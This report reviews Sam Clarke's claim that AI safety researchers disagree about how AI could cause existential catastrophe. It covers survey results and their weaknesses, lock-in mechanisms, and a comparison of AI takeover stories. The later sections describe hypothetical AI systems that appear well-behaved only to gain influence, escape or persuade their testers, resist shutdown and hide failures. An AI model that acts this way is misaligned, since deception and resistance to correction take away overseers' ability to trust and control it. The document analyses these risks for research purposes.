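# Sam Clarke on disagreement over AI risk scenarios and what it means for priorities

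## Sam Clarke's claim and the scenarios it concerns

Sam Clarke is a researcher in AI governance, the field that studies how laws, institutions and norms should steer AI development. Between 2020 and 2023 he argued that specialists disagree about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and that this disagreement should affect what the field works on. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A risk scenario, which many researchers also call a threat model, is an account of how AI could lead to such a catastrophe.

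The claim is more about how AI might cause a catastrophe than how likely one is. Two researchers can give the same probability of an AI catastrophe and still expect very different ones. One may fear that developers will lose control of an AI system, while the other fears a nuclear war that AI made more likely, so they will probably want different research and laws.

### Clarke's work

Clarke has a background in computer science and philosophy. An undated profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes him as Strategy Manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. Before that he studied the main sources of risk from advanced AI at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In 2026 GovAI's *Team* page no longer listed him.

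His writing on risk scenarios began with a summer research fellowship in 2020 at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford. The relevant works, by date:

- 20 September 2020: Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, examined one half of a much-discussed scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He spent about 70 hours on it, mostly during the fellowship, and talked to about ten people.
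- 8 June 2021: Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published a shortened account of a survey of AI safety and governance researchers that they had run in August 2020. The project grew out of the same fellowship and AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field.
- 2021: Clarke and Sammy Martin compared scenarios in which AI systems take control, in two posts. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* includes the first, *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, among its sources. The second, *Investigating AI takeover scenarios*, followed on 17 September.
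- 13 and 15 October 2021: Clarke wrote up the lessons of running the survey, and then a short post on general and specific arguments for trying to shape AI development.
- 18 January 2022: he posted an overview of AI governance as a field, and a note on structural risk, meaning harm that arises because AI changes people's incentives and not because someone misuses it or it malfunctions.
- August 2022: Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, covered lasting effects on science, cooperation, power, values and the ways people form beliefs. They had posted a version online in July.
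- 8 August 2022: Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, sorted the ways in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

Clarke then turned to how people defer to one another when they forecast AI progress, lessons from early electricity regulation for AI governance, and the skills the field lacks. As of June 2026, the latest posts listed under his name on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, were two pieces on those missing skills, both from 13 June 2023.

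### Why the question arose

For years the published case for AI risk rested largely on a single story. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, traced it to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and to earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or any human. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal in a way they never intended and cannot stop. In the standard toy example, a factory owner tells the system to maximise paperclip production, and it turns the world's resources into paperclips. Garfinkel doubted that one system would pull ahead so suddenly. He also thought the story roughly reversed the order of events in machine learning, since developers usually shape a system's behaviour with feedback while it is still becoming capable, rather than giving it a goal afterwards.

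The jump matters because much of the older argument depends on it. Adamczewski (2019) pointed out in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that without a jump, it is harder to see how a single system could overpower all the others, or why people could not fix bad behaviour by trial and error. Newer arguments often did not depend on a jump. Christiano and Katja Grace kept the worry about misalignment, the failure of AI systems to pursue what people want, but applied it to gradual progress. Other writers turned to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the early ones.

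In January 2019, Ngo (2019) identified at least six distinct arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, each of which a person might accept while rejecting the rest. This partly worried him, because if a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be rationalising, a danger that Garfinkel had called "justification drift". But he also cited Beth Barnes's comparison with people who worried about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. They could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, an uncontrolled chain reaction or political upheaval, and their shared worry would still have been sound. Ngo asked for more descriptions of how people would deploy advanced AI, and matching threat models.

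People were still scrutinising the older case when the survey went out. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview published a month earlier, in July 2020, revisited Bostrom's argument and the "brain in a box" picture of how advanced AI arrives.

Most of the alternatives existed only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review, so nobody could say which scenarios experts now found most plausible. Anyone who wanted to develop the less detailed scenarios had no guide to which to start with. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also thought that the full range of leading researchers' views should be public, because those researchers influence everyone else in a small field. They therefore asked researchers which scenarios they found plausible, and reported considerable disagreement.

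### The five scenarios in the survey

The survey covered the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussion, plus an "other scenarios" option. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then estimate the probability that each scenario was the cause. These conditional probabilities don't measure how likely such a catastrophe is.

In the "Superintelligence" scenario, the story told by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett later thought the name was probably a mistake, because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios and this is the one most readers remember. Clarke and Martin call it "brain-in-a-box" in their takeover posts.

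Christiano (2019) described two more scenarios in *What failure looks like*. Together they form his alternative to the familiar image of a powerful, malicious AI system taking its creators by surprise. He thought that image was probably wrong, though he expected something closer to it if AI progress were fast enough.

Part 1 starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to persuade a voter than to help that voter work out which candidate would bring about the society they want, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning widens this gap in difficulty, so institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that optimise stand-ins for what people care about. In time the stand-ins diverge from the real goals. A law enforcement system that must lower complaints and raise the public's sense of security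 ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People correct the measures until the system as a whole becomes too complex for human reasoning. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and most people are getting richer, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, even as humanity gradually loses its ability to steer society.

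Clarke saw a gap in this story in 2020. In his reading, AI does not directly kill everyone in Part 1, so the scenario is an existential catastrophe only if the bad state of affairs becomes permanent, which he called lock-in. Christiano's post did not make clear how likely lock-in was or how bad the resulting world would be.

In part 2, the systems seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because performing well gets it trusted and deployed. Favouring systems that seem well-behaved does not solve the problem, since seeming well-behaved then becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once, and then they have no more reason to cooperate. Christiano expected the breakdown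 to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with one automated failure setting off others. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. He did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

In a later note on Christiano's story, Clarke explained that the AI systems in both parts are equally general and equally goal-directed, and that in both they end up controlling humanity's future. He, Ngo and many other readers had thought that part 2 was about scheming agents and part 1 about tools, each limited to a narrow task and without goals of its own. The two parts differ in the goal the systems learn. In part 2, they learn to seek influence and behave well only while that helps them. In part 1, they learn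 to produce high scores instead of helping people get what they want. Using human ratings instead of crude statistics does not obviously fix this, because a system may learn to do whatever the raters will rate highly.

The correction makes the outcome of part 1 worse than it first appears. In Clarke's own short summary of the two parts, which starts from "many agentic AI systems", part 1 ends with humanity either extinct or mostly disempowered. The survey described part 1 more mildly, as a permanent loss of "some influence over the future", and did not specify what kind of system was involved. If Clarke and Ngo could misread Christiano here, some respondents may have too.

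In the last two scenarios, people cause the catastrophe through their own deliberate acts. In the war scenario, they fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, using AI-enabled, nuclear or other weapons. It counts as an AI scenario only if the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. The misuse scenario covers any other intentional use of AI that ends in existential catastrophe. Going by Ngo's list of arguments, this might include someone using AI to invent very destructive weapons, or a government using automated surveillance and enforcement to make its hold on power unbreakable.

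The definitions exclude some cases so that respondents would not count one catastrophe twice. The misuse scenario leaves out wars that would not have happened without AI, and part 1 leaves out any case in which part 2 or the "Superintelligence" scenario also occurs.

### Clarke's wider list of risks

Five scenarios were never meant to exhaust the subject, and two years after the survey Clarke drew up a broader scheme. He opened *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* by noting "wide disagreement/uncertainty" about which sources matter most, and he called the result a quick attempt that did not fully satisfy him. It has six groups:

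- Misaligned power-seeking: capable AI agents gain and keep power because power helps them reach almost any objective, and humanity permanently loses its own.
- AI-enabled dystopia: humanity gets stuck far short of its potential. A small group might use AI to control everyone else for a very long time. Competition might come to shape the future so strongly that people are powerless, even though they never hand control to AI. Or people might fix certain values or institutions in place too early, which Clarke called a "lame" future.
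- Dangerous technologies: AI makes it easier to design a deadly pathogen, or to find and destroy hidden nuclear launch sites, which would undermine deterrence.
- Conflict: AI makes wars more likely or more severe, for instance when automated military decisions escalate by mistake. Even a war that humanity survives erodes the trust it needs to deal with other dangers.
- Damaged public reasoning: persuasion tools and personalised media split people into closed communities and weaken trust in all sources of information, so that collective action becomes harder.
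- Suffering caused by conflict between AI systems: if it becomes possible to create digital people, an AI system might threaten to create suffering ones in order to extort concessions from those who care about them.

Clarke treated conflict and damaged public reasoning as risk factors, which leave humanity less able to handle other threats, while a pathogen that kills everyone is a catastrophe in itself. When a commenter proposed counting dangerous technologies as risk factors too, Clarke explained why he had kept them separate but admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. Nuclear war, for example, belongs with dangerous technologies if civilisation never recovers, and with conflict if it does.

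The survey's options cover this scheme unevenly. Three of the five named options fall into one of the six groups, misaligned power-seeking: "Superintelligence" and, on Clarke's corrected reading, both parts of "What failure looks like". The other two, war and misuse, have to represent most of the remaining groups. A respondent who mainly feared a "lame" future, or threats between AI systems, could choose only "other scenarios".

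Clarke's claim raises three separate questions. Do experts disagree about which scenario is most likely, or are they mostly just unsure? What does each scenario assume about the speed of AI progress, the number of powerful systems and people's failure to change course in time? And if experts do disagree, what should researchers and governments do differently?

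## What surveys show about expert disagreement

### The 2020 survey

Clarke's claim rests mainly on one questionnaire. In August 2020 he, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent it to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56%) replied. Some of the 135 worked independently. The others worked at leading organisations in the field, including university centres such as the Future of Humanity Institute, other research and policy institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the funder Open Philanthropy.

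*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* contains these results for the conditional probabilities that respondents gave to the five named scenarios and the "other scenarios" option:

| Statistic | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Median | 10–12.5% for each named scenario, 20% for "other scenarios" |
| Mean | 15–18% for each named scenario, 25% for "other scenarios" |
| Interquartile range | 15–31 percentage points, depending on the option |
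| Mean absolute deviation | 9–18 percentage points, depending on the option |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, which runs from 5% to 20% for "Superintelligence". Its mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a respondent's answer and the mean, is 13 points.

The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control: "Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like". Most respondents (69%) reported lowering their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett pointed out that these people may still believe in a sudden jump in capabilities but have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first.

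### Why similar medians do not mean agreement

Scott Alexander read the full paper, which the three never made public, and summarised it in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He reported that all the scenarios came out about equally likely except "other", which was higher. Similar medians don't show that experts consider the scenarios equally likely, because a median only gives the middle answer. The median for war would be 10% if all 75 respondents gave it a probability of 10%, but also if 37 gave it 1%, one gave it 10% and 37 gave it 60%.

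So the evidence for disagreement has to come from the spread of the answers. To show what a large spread would look like, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett imagined six camps of equal size, each completely certain of a different option. Take any one option. A sixth of the respondents give it 100% and the other five-sixths give it 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The believers are 83.3 points away from that mean and everyone else is 16.7 points away, which makes the mean absolute deviation

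(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 27.8 points.

At the other extreme, if everyone gives identical answers, it is 0. No set of answers with a mean of 16.7% can produce more than 27.8 points, so the benchmark is a true ceiling for an option with that mean. (For "other scenarios", with its mean of 25%, the ceiling is 37.5 points.)

The actual figures, between 9 and 18 points, are roughly a third to two-thirds of the six-camp value. The figure for "Superintelligence", 13 points, would result if, for example, half the respondents gave it 3% and the other half 29%. The two halves would then differ by a factor of about ten on the scenario that the field had discussed most.

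In the survey, 96% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% did so for at least two and 64% for at least three. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett listed these figures as signs of disagreement, but they could hold in a group that agrees perfectly. If every respondent gave misuse 5% and each of the other five options 19%, all of them would give at least one scenario 10% or less, and the mean absolute deviation would be 0. Evidence that respondents dismissed different scenarios comes instead from the interquartile ranges, the mean absolute deviations and the fact that every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

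### Divided, unsure, or both

The survey measured both how much researchers disagreed with each other and how unsure each one was, which are separate quantities. If every researcher gave each of the six options about 17%, they would all be very unsure but would agree completely. Disagreement would be as large as possible if they split into six camps, each certain of a different option, even though nobody would have any doubt.

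Respondents rated how certain they were of their answers on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one can be about the odds of a fair die). The median was 2, so respondents were unsure as well as divided.

Respondents' uncertainty about their own estimates somewhat weakens the evidence of disagreement. Someone who answers 5% but would have been just as happy with 15% adds to the spread without disagreeing with anyone. We can't tell from a single round of answers how much of the 9 to 18 points is this kind of noise. Asking the same people the same questions a few weeks later would give some idea. Noise seems unlikely to explain the estimates of 70% and above, but those were outliers.

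The survey answers look more like many loosely held individual opinions than the views of a few rival camps. If there were such camps, answers about different scenarios should have been correlated. For example, people who rated war highly might also have rated misuse highly. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked about this under the published results, and Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some scenarios.

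### Weaknesses in the design

In October 2021 Clarke wrote up what had gone wrong with the survey. None of the three people who ran it had experience with surveys. They learned a lot by working without an experienced colleague, but Clarke thought the resulting mistakes and trouble had plausibly outweighed that benefit.

Clarke's main regret was asking for precise probabilities of imprecisely defined scenarios. Several respondents objected that the scenarios overlapped, and he thought they were right. The team had struggled with this from the start. In about ten trial sessions, testers filled in a draft while thinking aloud, and after one tester persuaded the team to change whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, the next would suggest changing it back. Clarke also suspected that respondents filled in the details of a scenario in different ways. Two people could then give different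 numbers without disagreeing about the world, or the same number while thinking of different events, and the team would never notice. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from the survey's wording. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" was especially easy to interpret in different ways, and Clarke himself had misread it.

The definition of existential catastrophe caused a different problem, because it covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter noticed that this includes cases of too little AI. For example, if a nuclear war destroys civilisation in 2050, and an aligned AI system would have prevented it had anyone built one, the war counts. Another commenter objected that one question now combined the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little, although the remedies are opposites.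 The team had meant to include such cases but admitted that the instructions should have made this clear. In a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Schuett called the criticism justified. His best guess was that most respondents never thought of the issue and that it did not distort the results much, though he advised readers to take them "with a grain of salt". Anyone who read the definition literally would presumably have put these cases under "other scenarios", the option with the highest median.

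The team also asked respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This kept out snap guesses, but a slightly different set of people may have rated each scenario as a result. Clarke later warned that a high bar like this selects for people who take a scenario seriously, because they spend time on it. The rule may therefore have raised the estimates for the less familiar scenarios and pulled the medians closer together. Clarke thought it could also have weakened the correlations.

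The respondents had all been working on AI safety or governance, so they should not be treated as a sample of AI researchers in general. The 60 people who did not reply may also think differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, the respondents' median estimate for an AI catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. The selection of respondents weakens Clarke's claim less than it would weaken an estimate of total risk, because disagreement is more surprising among people who had mostly built careers around the same worry than between believers and sceptics.

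Outsiders can check little of this, because Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published only a shortened version of the results and had promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw answers. That promise became a nuisance when they wanted help with the analysis. They also had not registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which Clarke considered a reason to be more sceptical of the conclusions. Readers of an early draft told them its conclusions were flawed, and Clarke thought they had been a bit lucky that some fairly clear patterns remained. If he ran the survey again, he would ask more open questions, or consider interviews or the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons.

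### Whether the respondents thought independently

Alexander noticed in the full paper that respondents leaned slightly towards the risks in their own field. People in government and policy were more concerned about war and misuse, and people in technical work about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. He found the graphs hard to read but put the difference at something like 10% against 15%. This could mean that people know their own field's dangers best, or that they chose the field because of what already worried them. Either way, it explains little of the disagreement. Two equally large groups that differ by 5 points, with no differences inside each group, have a mean absolute deviation of only 2.5 points.

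It is hard to know how many independent opinions the 75 replies contain. Clarke (2022) raised a similar problem with timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that few of the people who state a timeline had worked one out for themselves. People might be treating each other's views as new evidence when those views all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

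*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers, "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each came up at least twice as often as any of the rest. Cotra had written a well-known timelines forecast at Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, each named about twice as often as anyone below these four. Because Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky rely on similar arguments, Clarke grouped them in a second analysis.

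Clarke was surprised by how many different people respondents deferred to, and by how many respondents relied on their own judgement. But he suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to the popular ones. He also thought that people with their own view may have been keener to respond, because it is "cool" to say so. The sample was self-selected, and respondents may have differed on what counted as deferring and what counted as thinking for themselves.

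The respondents to the deference survey were forum users answering about timelines, so it is only indirect evidence about researchers' views on risk scenarios. If deference is just as common among those researchers, its effect depends on whom they follow. If they all follow the same few thinkers, their answers will be similar, and the spread in the 2020 survey would understate how far independent judgements differ. If they follow different thinkers, the spread is real but may reflect disagreement among perhaps ten people, whose views the other respondents repeat. The weak correlations are slight evidence against this second possibility, since followers of the same person should give similar sets of answers.

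### Newer surveys

Respondents gave the 2020 answers more than six years ago, before ChatGPT existed. When a reader asked in 2022 about similar surveys of AI researchers in general, Clarke replied that the existing ones covered the overall probability of very bad outcomes but not the scenarios in detail. That has hardly changed, although several expert surveys from 2025 and 2026 include questions similar to the 2020 one without repeating it.

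Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wrote that data are lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited and mostly academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool, think that others overstate catastrophic risks, and know little of the safety literature. Those in the second expect advanced AI systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The two groups disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all, a question that the 2020 survey left out because its respondents had to assume a catastrophe. Only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, too few to show whether that group is still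 divided over scenarios.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. The median expert put the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The panel named likely causes only for a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. It ranked errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as the most likely causes, followed by military systems. This is not a ranking of existential scenarios, because the most likely cause of 50 deaths may not be a likely cause of extinction.

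Two larger surveys covered people's worries more broadly. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report an open-ended question they put to AI researchers in mid-2024 about what one thing worried them most. Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, 3,718 wrote a response. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%), while 4% named alignment and control and 3% existential risk. They did not ask what would be to blame if AI did destroy civilisation, and a researcher who worries most about misinformation may still have a firm opinion about that.

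*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method that Clarke had recommended. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks over the next five years, and 214 completed all three rounds. When the experts chose their top three concerns, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% included the centralisation of power, the second most common. If the choices had been spread evenly across the 24 risks, each would have received 12.5%.

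This is the best recent sign that the disagreement is real, because the method removes some of the noise in the 2020 results. Experts who had misunderstood a definition could correct themselves after seeing other people's reasons. Saeri and colleagues still found that the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and disagreed more about risks without a historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. However, they count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is far below an existential catastrophe. Each expert also rated the severity only of risks in their own area, so the figures don't show how any one person would divide the probability of a catastrophe among its possible causes.

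The people most like Clarke's respondents answered a poll in February 2026, before a summit for leaders in existential risk work. The 59 who agreed to share their answers put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 anywhere from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The organisers' only question about scenarios was where the field should put more effort. Seventy-three per cent wanted more effort on the risk of people using AI to seize power, while opinion leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. Someone can want more effort on a neglected danger without thinking it is the most likely one, so this poll does not replace the 2020 question either.

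The recent survey with the closest wording polled language models rather than people. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, and then for the most likely primary cause if it happened. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers about cause and competitive pressure 10%. Almost none named organisational failures or malicious use.

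Part of that unanimity comes from the format. The models had to pick one of four causes, so a model that assigns loss of control a 51% probability gives the same answer as one that assigns it 99%. The loss-of-control category also combines several scenarios that the 2020 survey treated separately. Since the median respondent in 2020 gave the three takeover scenarios 50% between them, many of those researchers might have picked loss of control as well. Kauk thinks the models largely repeat what humans have written, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus on AI risk that humans do not have.

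*Solving the Right Problem: Towards Researcher Consensus on AI Existential Threat Models* is a project collecting documents that describe how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, including the causal steps. It began with academic databases and the Alignment Forum, and also accepts book chapters and blog posts. The collection could give a future survey better-defined scenarios than Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had in 2020, but the number of documents about a scenario is a poor guide to how likely researchers think it is.

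## What the slow and multipolar scenarios assume

If AI becomes more capable gradually, people have years to notice that something is going wrong and change course. A slow scenario therefore needs a reason why they don't. In September 2020, Clarke tried to give one for part 1 of "What failure looks like", in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want.

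### Five mechanisms of lock-in

Clarke described five mechanisms that could make this situation permanent. The first three explain why people would go on using the systems even though some of them see the danger:

- Collective action problems: a company or government that gives up AI on its own loses profits, votes or influence to rivals that keep it. A police chief who stops using a biased prediction algorithm may see reported crime go up, which is bad for the chief's career.
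- Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them. Clarke's example was the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the US government in 2019.
- Genuine ambiguity: for a while, people are better off than they are today. Anyone who thinks the world is fine can point to excellent statistics, because the systems optimise exactly those statistics. Critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

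These three could merely delay a correction. The other two could prevent it altogether:

- Dependency: people come to need the systems too much to switch them off. Clarke compared this to electricity, which societies would hardly give up if research showed that it made the distant future worse. And if AI did the work of doctors and lawyers, most medical and law schools would probably close, so people would lose the skills to take the work back.
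- Opposition by the AI systems: shutting a system down lowers its score, so it has a reason to resist. A system with a narrow task might only do something small, such as giving better protection to people who don't file complaints. A more general one could divide its opponents' attention or cut funding for research on better systems.

In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in, and that the other three were relevant but less important. Shah doubted some of the details, suggesting that the biased police algorithm might still be better than the alternative if that meant more crime, higher costs and human bias. Shah also thought that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than the people they would replace. Clarke accepted the first point. On the second, he admitted that he had been imagining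 AI systems that replace whole institutions, but he thought competition might still push institutions towards arrangements nobody can understand.

Clarke considered one precedent, the colonisation of New Zealand, a fairly close analogy. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and metal tools, and the tribes without guns were devastated in the Musket Wars. But the sales were disastrous for the Māori as a whole, because the land let the British bring in more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The danger was not obvious at the time. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated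 land and went to war.

This case combines collective action problems, ambiguity and opposition. Clarke found other combinations in climate change and in the spread of farming, but he called reasoning from such cases far from decisive. He had picked cases where the mechanisms operated, and he left it to future work to look for cases where they failed. The precedents therefore show that lock-in can happen, but not how often. The British also had aims of their own that they were ready to fight for, and people dispute whether AI systems would have such aims.

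Clarke was also unsure whether faster progress would help. Climate change might have provoked a stronger response if its effects had appeared sooner. Warning shots are smaller accidents that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic. People may miss or ignore them if AI progress is too slow, but the first one may come too late if progress is too fast. He leaned towards thinking faster progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even once alarmed.

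### Seven takeover stories

In September 2021 Clarke and Martin compared part 1 with six other stories of AI takeover, which they defined as a scenario in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. All seven stories involve general, goal-directed systems, but they differ in whether capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems become misaligned. The misalignment can be outer, where the training objective rewards the wrong thing, or inner, where the system learns some goal other than the training objective.

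| Scenario | Main source | Speed | Dominant systems | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Brain-in-a-box" | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| "Flash economy" | Andrew Critch | Fast | Many | Outer |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | Christiano | Slow | Many | Outer |
| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Christiano | Slow | Many | Outer |
| "Production Web" | Andrew Critch | Slow | Many | Outer |
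| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Christiano | Slow | Many | Inner |
| "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage" | Kokotajlo | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

Most of the slow scenarios are multipolar, meaning they involve many powerful systems, but a scenario can have either property without the other. In "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months because developers share the breakthrough. In Kokotajlo's story, progress is gradual, but one system buys more computing power, improves itself and eventually defeats all its rivals.

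"Brain-in-a-box" and "Production Web" can both begin with the mistake of training AI to maximise production. In "brain-in-a-box", the decisions that matter come early, when developers choose to build the single system and perhaps to release it, though it might also escape or persuade its testers to let it out. After that, it improves too fast for anyone to correct. Because it starts with almost no resources, it needs extraordinary abilities, such as persuasion or hacking, to take control of infrastructure that belongs to others.

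In "Production Web", by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, many systems each fill a niche in the market and, over years, link up into a network that nobody planned. There are obvious signs that people are losing control, but the network makes money for its stakeholders, and captured regulators leave it alone. Short-term fixes keep it useful for a while. By the time its goals conflict with human survival, it is deeply embedded in the world economy. It uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out as a side effect.

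### The trade-off between pressure and capability

In the follow-up post, written with Clarke's help, Martin argued that fast scenarios assume progress so rapid that people have no time to respond, while slow scenarios assume that people have time but respond badly. Slow scenarios therefore require stronger competitive pressure (economic or political incentives to keep deploying AI despite known dangers) and poor decisions after warnings. The AI can be less capable in these scenarios, because people have already given it much of the power it needs. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" is the extreme case, since the systems never have to seize power.

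Slow scenarios also assume that misalignment is only partly fixable. If developers could correct every fault as it appeared, there would be no catastrophe, whereas if they could correct none, worsening accidents might frighten governments into stopping AI development. The danger arises when fixes work on weaker systems, people gain confidence and hand over more power, and then the fixes stop working.

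Martin offered two comparisons that point in opposite directions on whether competitive pressure could be that strong. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in every war where doing so might have brought a temporary advantage. But the world did not stop burning fossil fuels when the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. Which comparison fits better depends partly on how soon the damage follows the profit and whether it falls on the people who caused it. In part 1, the damage comes late and falls on everyone, as with climate change.

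These are judgements, and the two posts don't always agree. According to the first, "Another (outer) alignment failure story" probably needs stronger competitive pressure or faster progress than part 1, because more accidents become known. According to the follow-up, it assumes weaker pressure, because people work harder to fix the faults. Both readings are reasonable. The trade-off is useful for identifying a story's assumptions, but not for ranking the stories by probability.

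The 2020 survey's mean estimates, conditional on an AI catastrophe, were 16% for "Superintelligence", 18% for part 1 and 16% for part 2. Together the two slow stories received 34%, about twice as much as the fast one, but neither was far ahead of it individually. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that the less examined scenarios needed more scrutiny, which would be true even if "Superintelligence" were the most probable single cause.

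One commenter on the first post objected that a list of disasters obscures the good outcomes close to them. The commenter argued that AI systems in an economy would get ahead by providing services that others want, which rewards cooperation. People had also expected Standard Oil, IBM and the railroad trusts to take over, the commenter said, and competition and innovation had usually prevented it. One of the two authors replied that this was probably right to a degree, and that a lasting good outcome with many AI systems was possible if developers could keep fixing misalignment. But the author said that the old monopolies did not involve nonhuman actors that seek power, and expected humanity either to keep control of the future or to lose more and more of it, with little in between.

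In another exchange, Shah questioned why Clarke and Martin had linked a report on power-seeking AI by the researcher Joe Carlsmith to part 2 of "What failure looks like", since he thought it covered all the scenarios. Carlsmith confirmed that he had meant it to apply to basically all of them, fast or slow, with one system or many, as long as misaligned systems end up seeking power and this causes the catastrophe. If so, a method that reliably prevented AI systems from seeking power would help in nearly every row of the table. The differences between scenarios still affect when people could intervene, since a plan that relies on learning from accidents would not work in a "brain-in-a-box" scenario.

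### Losing control without power-seeking

More recent work questions whether the danger depends on AI systems seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improves only step by step and the systems never coordinate to take over. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states depend on human work. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work instead, wages disappear and most people lose their power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil states. If its police and soldiers are automated, they also can't refuse orders the way humans can.

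The obvious remedies may only shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who no longer earn wages, those people depend on its goodwill just as its reasons to help them weaken.

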